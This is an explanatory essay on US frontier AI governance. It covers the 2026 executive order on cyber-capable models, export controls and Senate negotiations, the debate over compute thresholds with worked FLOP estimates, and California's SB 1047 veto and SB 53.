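An Anthropic model called Mythos changed minds in the White House. In spring 2026 the company gave about 50 other companies a preview of the model, which was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that officials considered it a national security risk. Platformer reports that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to 120 companies. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products.

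Officials began discussing a formal review of new models before release. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give early access to the Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Only a year earlier, the administration had removed the word "safety" from the centre's name. This is a very clear case of a capability surprise, because the officials named the model that worried them and changed their policy soon afterwards.

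Some officials publicly compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI". Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May, with the heads of AI companies invited to the Oval Office, but he called off the signing a few hours beforehand. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) attributes the cancellation to an overnight campaign by Elon Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, who had recently left his job as White House AI adviser. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he did not want a "blocker" on America's lead over China.

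Trump signed a very similar order on 2 June. Sean Cooksey, a director at the lobbying firm BGR and former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought Sacks had succeeded in delaying the order but "lost the war". BGR (2026) found two notable differences between the draft and the final order. The draft would have let developers give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before sharing it with other partners, and the final order cut this to 30 days. Some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR. The final order also gave the Commerce Secretary a bigger consulting role.

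The draft of 21 May had already ruled out licensing, so the calls did not defeat it. Someone had dropped the "FDA for AI" idea earlier, while officials were writing the text, and there is no public account of who or why. The calls still look like effective lobbying, since the reversal came within hours, and the callers won a 12-day delay and a shorter review.

*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an order under which several agencies develop a secret set of tests for skill at cyberattacks. The director of the NSA uses these tests to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer may let the government examine it for up to 30 days, and the developer and the government then choose "trusted partners" who get it before everyone else. The order authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance,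 or permitting requirement".

A developer that declines faces no penalty, though Levi and colleagues warn that it might miss out on government contracts or early access to other companies' models. Senator Bernie Sanders complained that the order did almost nothing to protect Americans. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued by contrast that the scheme was not really voluntary and that officials could use it to control much more than security. Events that summer partly supported Thierer's view.

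### Case-by-case control in summer 2026

In June, Amazon told the government about a jailbreak (a way to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards) that affected Anthropic's models. The government responded with export controls, and Anthropic's best models, Fable and Mythos, were off the market for twenty days. US export law can require a company to get a licence before giving foreigners access to a technology, even inside the country. The administration therefore already had a licensing power over AI, but Congress had not designed it to check whether models were safe.

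OpenAI went through a milder version of this with its next model, GPT-5.6, which it released widely only after negotiating with the government. Altman called the process "very productive". The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release.

Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* describes companies scrambling to negotiate with several agencies that sometimes disagreed with each other. Officials and Anthropic had no shared standard for how serious a jailbreak had to be to justify action. One person familiar with the dispute thought such a standard might have made export controls unnecessary. The testing centre, which might have supplied one, had a budget of $15 million. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that the centre needed $84 million a year to do the work assigned to it in Trump's AI plan.

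So the government could keep a model off the market, but companies had no application to file, no published test to prepare for and no deadline for a decision. This is arguably worse for a developer than needing a licence. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, complained of "far too much confusion" about the vetting process. The government also acted without agreed tests, which weakens the argument that licensing must wait until researchers agree on them.

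### Three proposals for a regulator

That summer Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each published a plan for regulating frontier models. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* compares them:

| | Model | Who would be in charge | Power over releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | FAA | A federal agency | Could block a release from the first day |
| Hassabis | FINRA | A standards body that industry funds and the government oversees | Voluntary reviews at first, which could become a condition of selling in the US |
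| Altman | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | A US-led international forum | Certifies countries and companies, and limits access for those that fail |

All three wanted outside tests before a model's public release and rules that covered only the few most powerful models. Only Amodei's plan amounts to licensing from the start, though Hassabis's might become licensing later, depending on who decides when to make the reviews compulsory. Hassabis's plan was the most popular with other companies. Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised it, as did Musk, who had reportedly helped stop the May order a few weeks earlier.

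The IAEA is an odd model for a licensing body. It inspects nuclear sites to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons, but national regulators license the reactors. Altman's forum would need either national regulators under it or much more power than the IAEA has. He was consistent on this point, as OpenAI had suggested an IAEA for superintelligence in the same month as his first testimony. His plan also fits the narrow version of the self-interest explanation, because an international forum would take years to set up, while an American approval requirement could have delayed his next model.

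The old worry about entrenching incumbents applies to all three plans. Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts needed for a complex certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers do not. Agreement among the three market leaders is weak evidence that their plans would be good for anyone else.

### The Senate draft

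In September, John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was negotiating a Senate bill with Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They had not published a text, but Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports the terms that aides and others gave to Reuters. Developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

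Companies could apparently release a model unless the government objected, so this would not be a licence in the ordinary sense. If the regulator were short of staff, a model that nobody had time to review would go ahead, whereas licensing would keep it off the market until someone had reviewed it. Still, the proposal went much further than anything Altman had been willing to accept in June, and Cruz, who had presided over the "disastrous" hearing, was helping to write it.

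The negotiators disagreed about who would run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, which made it harder for some Democrats to support. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill the following week. A day later, Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* described a dispute over how far the bill should go, in which Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, had publicly voiced concerns. By 29 September the talks were at a standstill, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported. Cruz said he was frustrated and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

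### Cruz's objection and the White House accord

The same day, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass his AI Safety Board bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. Cruz objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). One objection is weak evidence of how many senators would have voted for the bill. Warner may have mainly wanted to get Cruz's opposition on the record before the election.

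Another of Warner's bills proposes a mandatory scheme similar to the voluntary one. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), it would require developers to give the NSA a model's weights at least 21 days before release, with fines of at least $100,000 a day. That minimum is nine days shorter than the access companies can offer under Trump's order. The bill's text (Office of Senator Warner, 2026) has no compute threshold. It covers models that perform well at tasks posing "a serious risk" to security or public health. It also covers models that someone could modify to perform well at those tasks, which would include many open models.

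Also on 29 September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump had ordered federal agencies that day to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) The signatories were Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

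- The company monitors what its models can do during training and deployment, including whether they might hack other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
- A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Under the accord, auditors report to the company's own board, and the government has no power to stop a release. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that some of the companies were already doing part of this.

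Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies "have to self-police". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that self-policing deserved so much trust after that summer's hacking incidents.

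The accord resembles FINRA but lacks the features that make FINRA effective. Brokerage firms have to join FINRA and can lose their business if it expels them, whereas an AI company that ignores its auditor loses only its reputation. But the signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Congress can quote this back to them, and the companies would find it awkward to call outside audits unworkable after agreeing to have them.

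### The position after the November elections

Within days of the accord, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Carter (2026) reports in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The move put AI policy under more senior officials in the White House but created no new legal powers over models.

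The Democrats' victory in November matters most for the committees. Cruz decides when the Commerce Committee votes on an AI bill, but he will lose that power in January 2027. Cantwell is next in line for the chair. Bills not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January will lapse, so Warner, Hawley and Blumenthal would have to reintroduce theirs. So would Sanders and Casar, whose bill to ban superintelligence also requires approval before release.

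In his essay of 30 November, Amodei asked Congress to let the government block training as well as release, which is stricter than the Senate draft. A Democratic majority could pass something similar in the House, but it would still need Republican votes in the Senate, where most bills need 60, and Trump could veto it. For now, a US developer needs no licence to release a frontier model, though releasing one without talking to the government first would be unwise.

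## Compute thresholds in US federal rules

Any rule for frontier models has to define which models it covers. Two federal rules under President Biden did this with a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP. An executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on their largest models, and the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 restricted exports of chips and models. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. His officials dropped the export rule that May, two days before companies had to comply with it.

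By then researchers had been criticising compute thresholds for about a year, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had seemed to prove them right by training a very capable model with remarkably little computation. But the administration gave other reasons for ending the two rules, and the threshold with them. It objected to what the rules made companies do.

### Why regulators chose training compute

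Companies can estimate training compute in advance, so officials could ask about dangerous models before anyone had built them. Heim and Koessler (2024) describe other advantages in *Training Compute Thresholds*. Training compute is a single number that is easy to calculate, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model or its training data. A developer might be able to lower a model's test score without making the model much worse, but training it with less compute and the same methods generally does make it worse. Compute also tracks cost. Heim and Koessler estimated that the computation cost about $7 million for a 10^25 FLOP model and about $70 million for a 10^26 FLOP model, so a university lab was unlikely to cross either threshold.

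Compute thresholds are useful only because compute is related to what a model can do. Researchers found regularities in this relationship, called scaling laws, by training many models of different sizes. As developers use more computation, models get steadily better at predicting text, and models that predict text better also tend to do better at other tasks. From about 2010, the computation used in the largest training runs grew roughly fourfold each year, and the models became more capable.

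### Estimating a model's training compute

A simple approximation gives the training compute of most language models:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are essentially the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from, often short words or parts of words. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, explain where the 6 comes from. To process one token, the model does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more, for a total of six. The formula leaves out the work of relating tokens to each other, which is usually a small share of the total in large models.

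Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3, released that December, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. This design, called a mixture of experts, sends each token through a few specialised parts of the model. It learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

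6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

| Model | Training compute | Compared with 10^25 (EU AI Act) | Compared with 10^26 (US rules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Almost 4 times the threshold | 38% of the threshold |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | A third of the threshold | 3% of the threshold |

Both models are well below the American threshold, and only Llama exceeds the European one. Yet DeepSeek-V3 used less than a tenth of Llama's computation and beat it on most of the tests that DeepSeek reported.

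The second calculation also depends on which parameters one counts. Counting all 671 billion would give 6 × 10^25 operations, well above the European threshold. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, complained that the existing rules did not explain how to treat such models. The natural reading of the US order is that only operations the computers actually performed should count, which gives the lower figure, but a company deciding whether it must report would want that stated explicitly.

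### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, powerful general-purpose models (Federal Register, 2023). Until the department wrote its own definition, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA.

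Companies had to report three kinds of information:

- their current and planned training runs, and how they protected them from hackers and spies
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they were protected
- the results of safety tests, including whether the model could help someone make biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself

Owners of computing clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. At full theoretical speed, a cluster at this threshold could train a 10^26 FLOP model in less than 12 days, so the government would have known about most places where a company could train such a model.

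The order gave the government no power to block a model, so a company could report alarming test results and release the model the next day. In September 2024, Commerce proposed a detailed rule that would have required quarterly reports and used the same 10^26 threshold for models, but it had not finished the rule when Biden left office.

The leading AI companies had promised that July to test their models before release, and they mostly did not fight the order. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, called the order a wish list of red tape. Republicans in Congress and free-market groups objected to its legal basis, the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. They argued that Congress had never meant the law to be used for supervising software. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal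 the order on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI.

Trump kept that promise within hours of taking office, with an order that revoked dozens of Biden's and gave no reason specific to AI. Three days later he signed another order describing the previous policies as barriers to American innovation. He still made this argument in June 2026, when he credited his administration with removing the "bureaucratic constraints" Biden had placed on developers, according to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

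The reporting duty is the clearest case so far of a proposal ended by a change of government. Trump's party opposed the duty itself rather than the threshold, along with parts of Biden's order unrelated to frontier models, such as those on discrimination. The order told the Commerce Secretary to update the technical conditions regularly, so a new secretary who thought 10^26 was the wrong number, or that compute was the wrong measure, could have changed them while leaving the order in place.

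### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, issued the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office. The Biden White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argued that AI technology should not move offshore and that the world's AI should run "on American rails". Chinese companies had also been getting around earlier controls by buying chips through foreign subsidiaries or renting computing power in other countries.

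Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) describes a rule that required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world and then sorted countries into three tiers:

| Tier | Countries | Advanced chips | Weights of closed models at or above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The US and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | Almost no restrictions | Almost no restrictions |
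| 2 | Most of the world, including Israel, Singapore and several EU members | A quota for each country until 2027, with more for approved data centres | Licence normally refused, but companies from tier 1 could keep weights in secure facilities there |
| 3 | China, Russia, Iran and about 20 others | Licence normally refused | Licence normally refused |

The quota for a tier 2 country equalled roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, enough for several large data centres but far fewer than the biggest American companies were buying.

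The compute threshold applied to the controls in the last column, which would have been the first US export controls on model weights, as Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* points out. The bureau justified the threshold by calling training compute a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. It exempted open models, whose weights anyone could already download, as well as closed models less powerful than the best open one. Gibson Dunn expected the bureau to raise the threshold over time.

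Most of the opposition was about chips. Nvidia attacked the rule on the day it came out, and the European Commission objected that it put some EU member states in tier 1 and others in tier 2. TechRound describes months of lobbying by chip designers and cloud companies, who warned that customers stuck waiting for American chips would turn to Chinese suppliers. Anthropic supported the rule and wanted parts of it strengthened, but the companies that sold chips and computing power had much more money at stake.

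The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (13 May 2025) gives two reasons for dropping the rule. Its requirements would have burdened companies and "stifled American innovation", and it would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the bureau had also called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". The announcement does not mention the compute threshold or the controls on model weights.

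Again, officials could have fixed a bad threshold by changing the number, or removed the controls on weights and kept the rest. Lobbying is a better explanation here than it was for the executive order, because the chip companies' complaints closely match the government's first reason. But the second reason was a complaint that foreign governments had made on their own behalf, and the new administration was already inclined to drop its predecessor's rules. Gibson Dunn's lawyers had still expected much of this rule to survive, because Trump also wanted to keep advanced technology from China.

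With the announcement, the bureau told its staff not to enforce the rule but did not legally repeal it. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked Congress's auditors to examine this instruction, and they concluded that it was itself a rule under the law that lets Congress review regulations, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In February 2026, Commerce sent a rule rescinding parts of the original rule for White House review, but withdrew it two weeks later (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). Commerce formally repealed the original rule only in November 2026 (Gayed, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, 2026). The 10^26 threshold for model weights had therefore been in the Code of Federal Regulations for 18 months with no practical effect.

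The regulation that repealed the Diffusion Rule also restored part of it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres abroad now need a licence to use advanced American chips if they provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The regulation also requires licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. Gibson Dunn was therefore partly right. The Trump administration came to share Biden's worry about Chinese companies renting chips, but it responded by controlling who uses the chips and did not bring back a threshold for models.

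### The technical case against compute thresholds

A fixed compute threshold becomes a less reliable guide to capability over time because developers keep finding better ways to train models. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite estimates that the computation needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of two to six each year. If it falls threefold each year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take about 10^25 in two years and 10^24 in four. Hooker found a similar trend among small open models. On one public leaderboard, the average score of the best ones rose from about 39% to 77% in two years, although the models were no bigger.

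Distillation further weakens the link between training compute and capability. A developer trains a smaller model on text produced by a large, capable one. The smaller model can gain much of the larger model's capability with a fraction of the computation, and a count of its training compute leaves out the computation used to train the larger model.

Developers can also use computation after training. A model that writes out long chains of reasoning, or tries a problem many times and picks the best answer, can do much better than if it answered at once. Hooker cites research suggesting that improvements made outside the main training run can match the gains from 5 to 20 times as much training compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that heavy use of computation after training could make a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it, which "threatens to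 break" the whole approach. Counting this computation toward the threshold would not help much, because whether a model counted as dangerous would then depend on how each customer used it. The gains level off, however, unless researchers find ways to make use of the extra computation, and giving an old model 100,000 times as much might waste most of it.

These trends are a reason to lower the threshold over time. But computation also gets cheaper, so more companies cross any fixed threshold, which is a reason to raise it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that by the end of 2028, 165 models will have passed 10^25 and 81 will have passed 10^26. Many of them will be well behind the frontier by then. A regulator who never changes the threshold could end up covering many ordinary models and still miss a dangerous one. Developers may also design their training to stay below the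 legal threshold.

Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research arm, made the best-known case against thresholds in July 2024. Her main complaint was that nobody had justified setting the line at 10^25 or 10^26. No model then in use had reached the American threshold. Researchers could predict fairly well how more compute would improve a model's text prediction, but not when it would produce a particular dangerous skill. She also pointed out that, under a threshold, two models trained with the same amount of compute count as equally risky even if only one has had safety training.

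The threshold for biological models supports her argument. A protein model called xTrimoPGLM had already exceeded it about sixfold, and several others were within a factor of ten of it, but none of them was clearly more dangerous than earlier models. The government seems to have set the threshold too low.

Hooker proposed a threshold that adjusts each year. Regulators would rank models on an index of several measures, possibly including compute, and examine the top 5 to 10%. The number of models would be more manageable, and small, efficient models could qualify. But developers could not be sure before training whether a model would qualify, because that would depend on what others released. A percentile cutoff would also require regulators to examine some models even if none were dangerous that year, and it could exclude some dangerous models if there were many.

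### The defence of a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept most of the technical points. They describe a chain of imperfect predictions, from compute to how well a model predicts text, then to its abilities, and then to its risks, and they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which also favours regulating compute, concedes that progress in hardware and software will make many such measures less effective over time.

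The defence of compute thresholds is that they only have to identify which models deserve a closer look. An airport metal detector cannot tell a knife from a belt buckle, but it is useful because a guard then checks. Similarly, a compute threshold should trigger light duties, such as notifying the government and testing the model, and the test results should determine what happens next. The more a rule burdens a company, the better the measure behind it should be. The critics now partly agree. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the literature and concludes that thresholds remain useful for selecting models to examine, but that regulators also need ways to oversee models in use.

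I find this argument convincing for Executive Order 14110, which asked companies only for information. I find it less convincing for the Diffusion Rule, under which compute determined whether a company in most of the world could obtain a model's weights at all, and no test could show that a particular model above the threshold was harmless. By Heim and Koessler's own reasoning, the rule should not have relied so heavily on a crude proxy.

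The filter is useless, however, if dangerous models fall below the threshold. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* answers that although small models sometimes beat larger ones, the most advanced language models have consistently been those with the most training compute. New dangers would therefore probably appear first in models above the threshold. This was a reasonable expectation in 2024, and DeepSeek soon tested it.

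### Whether DeepSeek changed policy

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 trained to reason at length before answering. It came close to OpenAI's o1, then one of the best reasoning models, on many maths and programming tests, and anyone could download it. A week later, Nvidia's market value fell by almost $600 billion in one day as investors wondered whether AI companies still needed so many chips.

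The surprise was partly about cost, which sounded impossibly low. DeepSeek put V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, not counting salaries or earlier experiments. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the run's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP would cost even less, about $2.3 million. The run was cheap because it needed much less computation than people expected, not because DeepSeek paid unusually low prices.

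R1 also illustrated the technical criticism, because it was near the frontier but had been trained with only a few percent of the compute set by the American threshold. DeepSeek had trained the base model very efficiently, and R1 improved its answers by using more computation when answering questions. DeepSeek also distilled R1 into several smaller models, and OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's own models.

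Defenders of thresholds could still point out that OpenAI had shown what o1 could do four months earlier. If the models trained with the most compute usually develop new abilities first, a reporting rule gives officials some warning of what cheaper models will soon be able to do. But four months is not long, and this argument does little to justify export controls, which are meant to stop other countries from catching up.

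The release of DeepSeek's R1 model cannot explain why Trump revoked the executive order. He revoked it the day R1 came out, a week before the stock market panic, and his party had promised six months earlier to do so. The order also would not have applied to a Chinese company training a model in China.

DeepSeek had more time to influence the decision on the Diffusion Rule, but there is little evidence that it did. Nvidia and the European Commission had raised their main objections before R1 existed. On 30 January, three days after the crash, Gibson Dunn still expected much of the rule to survive. The bureau's announcement in May did not mention DeepSeek. On the same day, the bureau warned companies about letting Chinese developers train models on American chips, which suggests that officials still thought chips mattered. People who wanted stricter controls could also cite DeepSeek, since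 its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money.

DeepSeek therefore changed the argument about thresholds much more than it changed federal policy. Critics could now cite a specific model instead of relying on trends and projections. But in 2025 officials neither lowered the 10^26 threshold nor replaced compute with another measure. Either response would have been good evidence that a capability surprise had influenced policy.

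Expert criticism is also hard to connect to the decisions. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argued against thresholds in spring 2024. Dean Ball, who wrote it, joined the White House as an AI adviser in April 2025, so someone there knew the technical objections well by the time the Diffusion Rule ended. But Trump had revoked the executive order before Ball arrived, and the reasons for dropping the Diffusion Rule were not the ones Ball or Hooker had given.

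### From compute to capability in 2026

Trump's June 2026 order on voluntary testing, which followed the alarm over Mythos, selects models by their hacking ability and contains no compute threshold. The order could cover an efficient model like R1 if it were good enough at cyberattacks, but not a huge model without that skill.

Trump's order is closer to what officials are worried about, but they hear about models later. Under Biden's order, the government would have learned of planned training runs, whereas Trump's relies on developers to come forward once they have a model to test. Trump's order is also narrower: Biden's covered biological weapons and self-replication as well as hacking, but a model that was dangerous only in biology would not be a covered frontier model under Trump's.

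The bills before Congress are split between the two measures. A law could also combine them, as Heim and Koessler recommended, by using compute to decide which models the government tests and the test results to decide what the developer has to do.

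## California's SB 1047 and the state laws that followed

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to identify the largest AI models and would have required their developers to take care to prevent catastrophes. He objected partly to selecting models by size. Federal officials dropped the same threshold in 2025, but exactly a year after the veto Newsom signed SB 53, which put it into California law. New York and Illinois then adopted it too.

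The state laws that followed kept SB 1047's threshold but dropped most of what the bill would have attached to it, including the duty to prevent harm, the state's power to sue for damages and the requirement to be able to switch a model off. They mainly require companies to publish their safety plans, follow them and report accidents.

### What SB 1047 required

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations if the computation cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The bill had no revenue test, so a start-up that raised enough money to train such a model would have had the same duties as Google.

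At Heim and Koessler's prices, 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, so the bill's $100 million cost test would have exempted some models just above the compute threshold. It would have exempted more each year, because computation gets cheaper and the bill adjusted that amount only for inflation.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol that described the planned tests and the conditions for a shutdown. Before using the model for anything except training and testing, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm" and take reasonable care to prevent one. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not use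 or release the model.

SB 1047 would have let companies judge the risk themselves and release models without government approval, so it was not a licensing system. An independent auditor would have checked their compliance every year from 2026, and they would have had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. A new Board of Frontier Models would have approved changes to the thresholds, not individual models.

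The attorney general could sue for damages or a court order. Fines were possible only if a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. They could reach 10% of the cost of the model's training computation for a first violation and 30% for later ones. If that computation cost $500 million, the maximum fine was $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a later one.

### Changes before the final vote

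Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists at least six amended versions. The first version also covered models trained with less computation if they were likely to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Wiener replaced this clause with the $100 million cost test after start-ups complained that they could not tell whether the bill applied to them. He also limited the shutdown requirement to copies that the developer controlled, because open-source developers pointed out that they could not shut down copies other people had downloaded.

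The biggest cuts came in August, after Anthropic offered in a letter to support the bill if Wiener amended it. The company wanted him to drop a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, stop the state from punishing developers before any harm had occurred, and have courts consider the quality of a company's safety protocol when deciding whether it had been careful enough. Wiener replaced the division with the much weaker board, restricted fines to cases of harm or imminent threat, and added the clause on safety protocols. He also removed the threat of perjury charges for false safety statements, which had alarmed founders and investors, and set the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning.

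Wiener openly credited Anthropic with several of these changes, so a company almost certainly shaped the text. But the companies that wanted no bill at all kept fighting it.

### Supporters and opponents

Anthropic told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that Congress should regulate frontier models and that a state law might drive companies out of California. OpenAI's chief executive had asked the Senate for a federal licensing agency 15 months earlier. That request is compatible with opposing a state law, but SB 1047 was much milder than a licensing requirement and much closer to becoming law. Google and Meta also opposed the bill, while Elon Musk, who owned a competing company, supported it.

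The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator campaigned against the bill. So did several Democratic members of Congress from California, including Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker.

Among academics, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig supported the bill, while Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun opposed it. Li argued that developers would stop publishing their models if they might be held responsible for what others did with them, which would hurt universities that depend on open models. Supporters replied that the bill required reasonable care, not a guarantee. This was limited reassurance, because nobody knew what a court would consider reasonable for a model that anyone could modify.

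Legislators had fewer doubts. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) opened its analysis by quoting a letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warned of risks up to human extinction. The Senate had already passed an earlier version by 32 to 1. According to the Wikipedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, the final votes in August were 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. Supporters were six short in the Assembly, and the legislature had not overridden a governor in more than 40 years.

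### Newsom's veto

Newsom (2024) gave two main reasons in his veto message of 29 September. He argued that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored how people used a model and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. Newsom agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and he was willing to have the state act alone if Congress did nothing.

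Newsom's argument about small models looked prescient three months later, when DeepSeek released V3. SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the compute threshold every year from 2027, which partly met his demand for a law that could keep up with the technology. But the agency could not have removed the $100 million cost test, so it could not have extended the bill to a model that cost as little to train as V3.

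However, the veto left large models without these rules and did nothing about small ones. The complaint about basic functions is also weak for the kinds of harm the bill covered, because a model that can help someone build a biological weapon is dangerous if a thief copies it, even if its owner only uses it to answer customers' emails.

CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, thanked Newsom for the veto and said the bill would have stifled innovation. The groups behind the bill, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, promised to keep working on legislation in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024).

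### The expert report and SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had recruited experts to advise the state (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). According to California Compute, they included Li and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. The group's third leader was Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court.

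A June 2025 report by a panel that included a prominent opponent of SB 1047 nevertheless recommended making companies disclose more about their safety practices, protecting whistleblowers, having outsiders assess models and setting up a system for reporting incidents. The panel considered training compute the most practical of the cost-based thresholds, though usually best combined with other measures.

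Wiener rewrote another of his bills, SB 53, to follow the report, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. The law requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed, and OpenAI and Meta spoke well of it after Newsom signed it.

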